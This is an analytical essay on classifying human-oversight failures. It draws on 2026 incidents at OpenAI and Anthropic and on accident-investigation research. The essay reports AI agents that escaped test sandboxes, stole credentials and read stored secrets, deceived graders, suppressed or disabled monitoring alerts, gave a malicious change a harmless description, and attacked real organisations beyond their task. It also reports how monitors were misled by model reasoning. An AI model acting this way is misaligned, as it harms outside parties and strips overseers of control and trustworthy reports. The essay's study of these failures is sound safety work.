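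On 27 June the rule should have led to a pause, because the responders knew the alert was real. However, they could have argued that hacking activity in a hacking test is a false alarm by definition. The time limit therefore depends on the severity triggers, because without a list of what counts as serious, responders can clear an alert by explaining it.

The rule's value is clearer on 19 July, because OpenAI gives the times.

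| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 12:33 | A pause would have been due under the 30-minute rule |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

Some of those secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool. Even if staff had received the alert half an hour later, a pause would have been due at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft. This assumes that the alert counted as urgent and that a pause would have taken effect at once, which may not have been possible. OpenAI's plan includes new tools to find and halt tests by type, so its staff probably lacked a fast and reliable way to do so.

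The plan includes round-the-clock alerts but doesn't mention more people to answer them, and the only training it discusses is for the models, not staff. OpenAI may have found no problem with staffing or training, may not have finished looking, or may have chosen not to publish what it found. Wider monitoring will also produce more alerts. If most of them are false, responders with a 30-minute limit will have a reason to dismiss later ones as false too.

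### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI's current system examines the reasoning that models write out as they work, along with their actions. The company says that if this system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

The timeline allows for an alarm more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, but they had been back on the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days earlier. A monitor could have missed the first two days of activity and still raised an alarm before 04:38 on 10 July.

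OpenAI gives no method or figures for the monitoring claim, but it does report a related test. It ran a different automated reviewer, one it uses in its products, on a set of the agents' runs from the incident. That reviewer would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

The biggest gap is the missing number of false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm on every hacking test would also have raised one before 10 July, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, since it says it improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, mixed with ordinary runs, and would report both how many incidents the monitor caught and how often it raised a false alarm.

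July was probably an easy case for monitoring, too, because the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has cautioned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A monitoring system that would have worked in July may not work on later models.

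Even if the claim is correct, the extra day of warning would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did to earlier alerts. OpenAI had one alert 14 days before the breach and another six days before it. Staff investigated both, and the tests continued. The rule about pausing is therefore at least as important as the monitor.

### What had changed by November

On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Nine days earlier, it had announced Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads, which appears to be the shutdown tool it had promised in August. In August, monitoring all internal uses in which a model has tools was still a goal. OpenAI now does this, according to EconoTimes'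 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The new figure of 35 seconds is not directly comparable with the five and a half hours of 19 July, because it is measured from when somebody gives the order, while the earlier figure was measured from the alert. If responders spent most of that Sunday working out what was happening, a faster stop control would have saved little time.

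Better evidence of change comes from September, when a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. It has reported no pause after similar behaviour was seen in May. But by September the company was under investigation and much of the industry was watching, so one pause cannot show how staff will treat a minor alert when there is less scrutiny.

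### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments adequately, and misleading the public about its safety practices. The state wants court orders to change those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

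Bonta offers a different root cause from OpenAI's. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and that he rejected blaming machines. None of the six labels covers culture, which would be an organisation-level cause of the missing rules and the narrow monitoring. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a company in a hurry may well neglect to write rules for stopping tests. But they lead to different remedies, because a new procedure would not do much in a company where people expect trouble for using it.

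The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If many of these incidents happened before July, they would be strong evidence that managers had reason to expect another, but the total alone doesn't show when they happened. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

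OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes. But the fact that other companies' agents may also leave their sandboxes would not explain why OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June.

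Alabama's attorney general had gone further in August, announcing a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). By OpenAI's own account, however, the company had some oversight, including monitoring tools, people on call, and responders who found the message board two weeks before the break-in. The messages those people sent on 27 June would show whether anyone argued for stopping the run, and whether the reply was about the evidence or the schedule.

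## How far a classification can be trusted

OpenAI's remedies suggest that it blames missing rules for its slow response, while California's attorney general blames the company's culture. Both have a stake in the answer, but analysts without one can also disagree. If one analyst would classify a case as a training failure and another as a workload failure, a rise in recorded training failures may only mean that the analyst has changed.

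### Measuring agreement

Suppose two analysts at the benefits office separately attribute 100 missed errors to training, workload or technical problems, and choose the same cause for 70 of them. They would have agreed on some of those by chance, even without reading the files.

| Label | Analyst A | Analyst B | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Workload | 30 | 20 | 6 |
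| Technical | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Analyst A uses "training" for 50 percent of cases and analyst B for 60 percent, so they would both choose it by chance in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of cases. Adding the other labels gives a chance agreement of 40 percent. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

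Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These analysts achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If two analysts each label 90 percent of cases "personnel" and the rest "technical", they will agree by chance 82 percent of the time. An observed agreement of 85 percent then gives a kappa of only about 0.17. An office that blames the overseer for almost everything can therefore look very consistent if it reports only the percentage of agreement.

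A high kappa also doesn't mean the labels are correct, because two analysts who follow the same bad rule will agree on wrong labels.

### Two studies of HFACS with different results

Ergai and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course in the scheme. Each sorted 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 categories, and sorted them again two weeks later. The study found the scheme reliable using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many coders. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more than with one another. Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-wrote the paper.

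Olsen and Shorrock (2010) got a much worse result in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, which tested the Australian Defence Force's version at an air traffic control unit. Many people coded the same two incident reports, one person recoded a large set that other analysts had already coded, and four people repeated their own coding months later. Agreement was low in all three tests. It was low for the broad categories as well as the detailed codes, so an organisation can't assume that people will apply a short list like the six labels consistently.

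Ergai's participants received causal factors that somebody else had picked out, whereas an investigator has to decide which facts are causes. Two analysts may agree that "2.4 minutes for a four-minute check" belongs under workload and still disagree about whether it contributed to the error. Olsen and Shorrock's coders instead worked from incident reports, which is closer to an investigator's work. But they used an adapted scheme at a single unit, so their result may be weaker evidence about HFACS in general.

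Reliability can also vary within one scheme. In *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, Li and Harris (2006) had two analysts code 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across categories, and simple agreement from 72 to 96 percent. The total for one category may therefore deserve much more confidence than the total for another.

There seems to be no comparable study of any scheme for AI oversight. An organisation could run a small one by having two people separately label the same 50 past cases. Their disagreements would show where the scheme needs a clearer rule.

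### Hindsight bias

Investigators who use CAST try to avoid hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. The tendency to judge a decision by its result is more precisely called outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in cases that each had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

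Knowing the outcome of a mistake can change how an investigator classifies it. Suppose two reviewers at a benefits office make the same mistake in the same way. One applicant phones the next day and gets his money, while the other loses his home. The investigator may call the first mistake a slip and the second negligence, and record a personnel cause only for the second.

The office can reduce the effect by giving other reviewers the file without the outcome, mixed in with files where nothing went wrong. This is harder after a famous failure. Few people who work in AI security could now review OpenAI's 27 June alert without knowing what followed.

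### What the manual tells investigators to look for

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which causes combine along a path to the harm. Most manuals focused on people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model in its manual, and that those causes then become the things to fix.

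This study examined manuals, so it is stronger evidence of what investigators are told to do than of what they do. But NASA's rules direct analysts towards organisational factors, while the US military's direct them towards individual preconditions. If both organisations investigated the same 100 missed errors, NASA would probably report more organisational causes and the military more individual ones. Kappa could still be high within each organisation, because it would measure agreement between analysts who share a manual.

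### Language models as coders

Organisations with thousands of reports have good reason to let a language model classify them. In an early test, Tikayat Ray and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT identify human-factors issues in aviation incident reports. About 61 percent of the issues it named matched those identified by safety analysts. Current models are far more capable, but investigations of AI incidents in 2026 still found problems with using them this way.

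In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had only days to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist.

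The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious software change a harmless-sounding description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself been about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it.

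Anthropic ran a more controlled test after its models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. It gave the transcripts to an automated monitor that flags reckless actions. When the monitor could read Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as a simulation, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A human investigator who relies too heavily on the overseer's account risks being misled in a similar way.

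But removing the reasoning does not always help. Anthropic thinks that in another incident the monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. It would be safer to code each case with and without the reasoning and have a person examine the cases where the results differ.

Anthropic trusts its automated graders more for comparisons than for absolute rates. A grader that is too lenient will probably be lenient under both conditions being compared, so the difference between them may still be informative. Similarly, a language model that classifies oversight failures could help check whether workload causes are becoming more common, even if nobody should rely on its exact total. This works only if the model and its instructions stay the same.

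### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic's account of its incidents changed twice in six weeks. The company began looking for incidents on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had found three by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests took place in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they attacked the systems of three real organisations.

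| Date | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment |
| 31 August | A failure of operational security, together with two alignment problems |
| 9 September | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, exposed by a configuration error |

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they encountered was part of the test. It also acknowledged that the two kinds of failure are not sharply distinct.

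Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took an intermediate position a month later. It named "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but said the company had not yet established whether the models knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

The number of incidents also changed, from three to four. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to decide where to look. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, which had not yet started its outside investigation.

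Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but only if the first scan selected the right transcripts and Claude judged them correctly.

### Why the diagnosis changed

The July diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that the analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic had run experiments by September.

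In one test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed, piece by piece, the evidence the model had seen during the incident. They judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment about only around 1 percent during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so missing information alone does not explain why it rarely did so at the time.

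Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before a harmful step, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model mentioned that they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still took actions outside its task in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the real internet reliably stopped it from following its original plan.

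Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, so "the model thought it was a simulation" is the wrong explanation for this incident. In replays, it acted against the company 69 percent of the time, and evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

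The third model, an unreleased research model, had stopped when it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5 or 6 percent of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Accident investigators can rarely replay a failure like this. The NTSB could not rerun the Uber crash a hundred times, with and without a second operator in the car. But replays also have limits, since they start partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, and automated graders score the results. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it would mean for a model to hold a belief. The company does not report how often, so outsiders cannot calculate a kappa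 score to measure their agreement.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* cautions against treating a harmful action alone as proof that a model is misaligned, because researchers who have looked into such behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. But Anthropic's mistake in July was to favour the benign explanation before testing it.

### A configuration error and a reckless model

The September diagnosis did not replace the operational cause. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It calls the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' behaviour a second failure.

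| Internet access | Model's behaviour | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Reckless | No harm outside the test, and nobody learns of the recklessness |
| Open by mistake | Stops at the first sign that a system is real | Little or no harm |
| Open by mistake | Reckless | The incidents that occurred |

Changing either cause would probably have prevented most of the harm, as with the slow alert and the slow manager at the benefits office, but the two causes need different remedies. Isolating the environment protects outsiders during the next test but does not change the model.

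The UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain the incident there. In Anthropic's tests, however, the setup may have made the behaviour worse. The instructions contained a false statement about internet access, and one invented target had the same name as a real website.

Neither cause explains why the people running the tests noticed nothing. Anthropic's July account of this failure fits two of the six labels. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, which is a procedural cause, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, which is a technical one. In August, Anthropic added that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards. The earliest known incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

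An oversight failure may also have contributed to the models' behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on many practice tasks, and automated tools flag the flawed ones for human reviewers. By spring 2026, new tasks were arriving faster than the company could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the flawed task stayed in use. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents. If so, the AI failure and the oversight failure were part of the same causal chain, because an earlier lapse in human review helped produce the behaviour that later reviewers missed.

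Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms of it appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of the training episodes Anthropic examined, but did not become more common as training went on. This suggests the training was not directly rewarding them.

It did find a probable contributing factor. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early forms of tasks designed to teach the model when to stop. It released the version trained without these tasks, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. The extra training reduced the problem but did not remove it, so an incident form with a single box for "root cause" would have no good place for this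 finding.

### Who investigates

In this case, Anthropic both built the models and diagnosed them. It had access to the transcripts, training data and staff that no outsider could have matched in July. Its later diagnosis is less flattering to its models than the first, which is some reason to believe it. But Anthropic also chose which experiments to run and which results to publish, and it reported at the same time that its newer models behaved better.

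On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would determine what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies addressed the causes. They would need to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

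The investigation at OpenAI the following month fell well short of this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, agreed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree |
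| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July | Wide access, including outside the dates of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |
| Models | Run all those involved | Could not run the main one | In July, the two were discussing access to run them |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, most of which concerned what the agents did and why. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists the effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's own inquiry among the subjects out of scope. The researchers therefore couldn't say why staff let the June test continue, which is the main question about human oversight. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm the report's account of those decisions.

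OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers could say whether a removal mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

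METR's position at Anthropic has since improved. In October, Anthropic could still veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. Under the arrangement described in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), six METR staff get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories.

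SE Gyges had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The new terms don't fully resolve any of these objections. The NTSB, by contrast, had a legal mandate to investigate the Tempe crash and did not need Uber's invitation. But METR has shown that it can disagree with Anthropic in public. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

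That review was separate from the investigation of the incidents. If METR's eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September and were not extended, they ended in early November. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so another team could use it to classify the causes before reading Anthropic's conclusions, and then compare the results.

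## Telling individual fault from faulty design

Two analysts can agree on the label for an oversight failure and still disagree about who, if anyone, deserves blame. At the benefits office, a reviewer approved a recommendation to stop a man's payments but had not opened the letter showing that he had lost his job. Investigators could put that omission under at least four labels, but they could not tell from any of them who was to blame.

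| Label | What the office would change | Who might be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Who does the job, or how the office checks fitness for it | The reviewer, if she came to work drunk; nobody, if she was falling ill without knowing it |
| Training | The course | The reviewer, if she skipped it; the manager, if the manager cancelled it; nobody, if the problem with the earnings data was new |
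| Workload | The target or the staffing | The manager, if reviewers had complained about the target; the reviewer, if she took on extra cases for a bonus |
| Technical | The screen | The supplier, if it knew that reviewers overlooked new letters; nobody, if careful tests had found no problem |

Investigators can use a root-cause label to find a place to intervene. To judge whether anyone is to blame, they also have to know what each person knew at the time and what that person could have done instead.

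### The substitution test

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, recommends a test he credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone of comparable qualifications and experience, and ask whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blame serves only to hide faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar. If they couldn't, he considers blame inappropriate.

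These two questions can have different answers. Suppose the reviewer's three colleagues, who have the same target of 150 cases a day, open every document in 60 percent of their cases. A substitute would then probably have opened the employer's letter, so the reviewer fails the test. But none of her colleagues could be sure they would have opened it, so she passes when investigators ask her peers.

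The 60 percent also leads to an odd result if the test is applied to single cases. Each colleague leaves documents unopened in 60 cases a day, and a substitute would probably have done better in any one of them. Every colleague would therefore fail the test dozens of times a day, even though they all perform equally well. It makes more sense to apply the test to the whole shift. No comparable person could have fully checked all 150 cases, because that takes ten hours and reviewers have six. The reviewer therefore passes unless she opens far fewer documents than her colleagues do.

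In Reason's decision tree, investigators apply the substitution test only after settling several other questions. They first ask whether the person intended the act and the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a rule. If the reviewer knowingly skipped the letter, they ask whether the rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. A four-minute check is not workable in 2.4 minutes, so Reason would call skipping it a system-induced violation. On a quiet day, with 4.8 minutes a case, the same omission might be reckless. Reason estimates from experience, without giving a count, that 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

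Failing the test does not prove guilt either. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. Reason accepts that the technician would fail the test, since a properly trained colleague would have done the work differently. But he was hardworking and largely self-taught, and nobody had trained or supervised him adequately. For such cases, EPUT, a British health service trust, tells managers in its guide to ask whether peers would have behaved the same way, whether the person missed training that the peers received, and whether senior staff failed to provide the usual supervision. A yes to any of these questions counts against singling out the individual.

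### When everybody has the same bad habit

Suppose all the reviewers stopped opening letters months ago, on quiet days as well as busy ones, because the system was nearly always right. Any colleague would also have left the letter unopened, so every reviewer passes the test, even though the office no longer has a working check.

Hospitals have had this problem with hand-washing, as David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who advises them on safety, describes in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, but doctors on their rounds followed the hand-hygiene standard only about half the time, and nobody disciplined them for it. Marx observes that such a norm looks reckless to people outside the hospital. A substitute doctor from the same ward would probably not have considered it reckless.

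*Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes a case in which the test gives a useful but incomplete answer. An anaesthetist reached into a drawer that held two vials, both with yellow labels and yellow caps, and gave the patient more of a paralysing drug instead of the drug that reverses it. The patient was unharmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger. He passes the test, and the hospital should obviously change the vials. But none of his colleagues had spoken out about the risk, and the test does not help us decide whether they should have.

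Investigators can avoid the problem by taking the substitute from somewhere else. The benefits office could ask reviewers in another town, with the same software and a similar queue, to review its files. If they open the letters, the habit of skipping them is local, and investigators can find out who noticed it and let it continue. If they skip the letters too, the software or the size of the queue probably encourages the habit.

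### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

In a just culture, people can report their mistakes without fear of punishment but still have to answer for unacceptable conduct. Marx divides conduct into three classes, each with its own response. The examples here come from the benefits office.

| Class | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an inadvertent slip | She means to open the letter but clicks on an older one | Make the slip harder to commit |
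| At-risk behaviour: a short cut that the person believes is acceptable | She skips letters whenever the system reports high confidence | Coach her, and change whatever rewards the short cut |
| Recklessness: a choice to put others in harm's way | She approves a batch unread to leave early, knowing that people may lose their income | Punish her |

Marx wants organisations to judge the choice and ignore the outcome. The reviewer who approved the batch unread would face the same penalty whether every recommendation in it was right or ten people lost their rent money. This would remove much of the outcome bias that distorts judgments of care, but Marx found that hospitals were far from doing it. Staff often excused a doctor if no patient had come to harm, and they judged the same lapse in hand hygiene radically differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had committed it.

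The border between at-risk behaviour and recklessness also depends on whether managers enforce the rules. Marx says that a hospital may declare it reckless to skip the "time out", a final check before surgery, but that if managers then tolerate skipping it, the conduct becomes merely at-risk again. The same conduct by a reviewer could therefore be reckless only in an office that enforces its rules. This makes some sense, because a rule that nobody enforces gives staff less warning. But it also lets lax managers lower the culpability of their staff, so investigators who excuse the reviewer on these grounds should examine the manager next.

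### Who draws the line

Dekker thinks culpability is a judgment that somebody makes after an act, not a property that investigators find in it. In his view, a clearer line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct would not solve the problem, because what matters is who has the power to make that judgment.

Dekker's example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where prosecutors charged him with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after his operations. Dekker argues that the deaths could also count as a training problem, if nobody regularly tested surgeons' skills; an organisational problem, since the surgeon testified that he had only medical students to assist him; or a problem with how countries admit surgeons from abroad. Each account leads to a different remedy, and only the criminal one leads to punishment.

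At the benefits office, the manager who set the target would be a poor judge of the reviewer, because a finding of recklessness would draw attention away from the target. Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the line of management handle incidents, with advice from peers of the person involved. He sees the same danger in letting a regulator prosecute, since its own weak supervision may have contributed to the accident. Even a neutral judge will not satisfy everyone because, as Dekker told PSNet, what is just to one person can seem deeply unjust to another. The man who lost his payments may want somebody punished, while the reviewers want a lower target.

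Some accounts of a failure are better supported than others. If the log shows that the reviewer had 40 cases that day and spent the afternoon shopping online, the workload account is false. Dekker accepts that someone has to draw the line between individual fault and faulty design, but he objects to guidance that treats the line as if it already existed.

He also argues on practical grounds that the threat of prosecution stops people from reporting errors but not from making them. He cites a 50 percent drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors gained access to a recording from a fatal crash. Neither case is a controlled comparison, but the motive for withholding evidence is easy to understand. An AI overseer's account is often the only evidence of what she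 noticed on the screen, so investigators lose important information if she is afraid to give it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for cases where people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but blaming the operator protects the technology and the less visible people behind it, even if nobody intends this.

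One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that the accident had begun with a clogged filter. Filters of that kind had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix the problem.

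The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges. Her evidence comes mostly from news coverage and popular accounts, so it shows whom the public heard about, not how employers or courts treated the operators. Calling someone a "moral crumple zone" also presupposes that the person had little control, which investigators have to establish. The term fits the Three Mile Island operators better than the Uber operator in Tempe, who was the only person prosecuted over that crash but could have braked if she had been watching the road.

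The benefits reviewer's case falls between individual fault and faulty design. She could have opened any particular letter, but not all of them. The office is using her as a crumple zone if it blames her for the number of errors she lets through, but it may be right to blame her for ignoring a letter on a quiet afternoon.

### The case for blaming individuals

Attributing failures to the system can shield people who deserve blame. Even Reason, who did much to popularise such explanations, calls a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". Front-line workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and they lose respect for a disciplinary system that leaves those colleagues unpunished. These workers may also be the people a reckless colleague is most likely to hurt.

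Some failures have an obvious personal element. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below airfield level. The captain stopped the descent just over 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason regards the illness as a mitigating factor but still calls the conduct reprehensible. A better procedure for reading back altitudes might have caught the error, but the co-pilot would still have been unfit to fly.

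Individual managers and designers make the decisions behind a faulty design. A target that was too high is a fault in the system, but a particular manager set it without timing a single review. Investigators can apply the substitution test to the manager as well. If most managers in that position would have timed a few reviews first, this one bears more responsibility than the reviewer. If most would have set the target by dividing the cases by the number of staff, the manager passes the test, and the investigators should look at whoever decided the budget. Dekker points out that managers may have faced conflicting goals just as their staff did.

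If everyone in the chain passes, nobody deserves punishment, but the office still owes the man his money and has to change the target. Dekker stresses that a blame-free system can still hold people accountable by having them explain what they did and take responsibility for improvements. He also accepts that front-line workers always have some discretion that no redesign can remove, and asks organisations to state where it begins and ends. If an office does not let a reviewer delay a case, it cannot fairly hold her responsible for not delaying it.

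### How people divide blame between humans and machines

People who judge such cases don't reliably reduce the blame when the human had less chance to act. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read one of five versions of a story about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been attentive or had been distracted for a shorter or longer time by a screen or by daydreaming.

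Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness on a 100-point scale, and lower for ability to intervene, but did not rate them less responsible. They held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They gave drivers whose minds had wandered no significant credit for not having chosen to be distracted. Because the question covered legal and moral responsibility together, some participants may only have meant that taking over was the driver's job.

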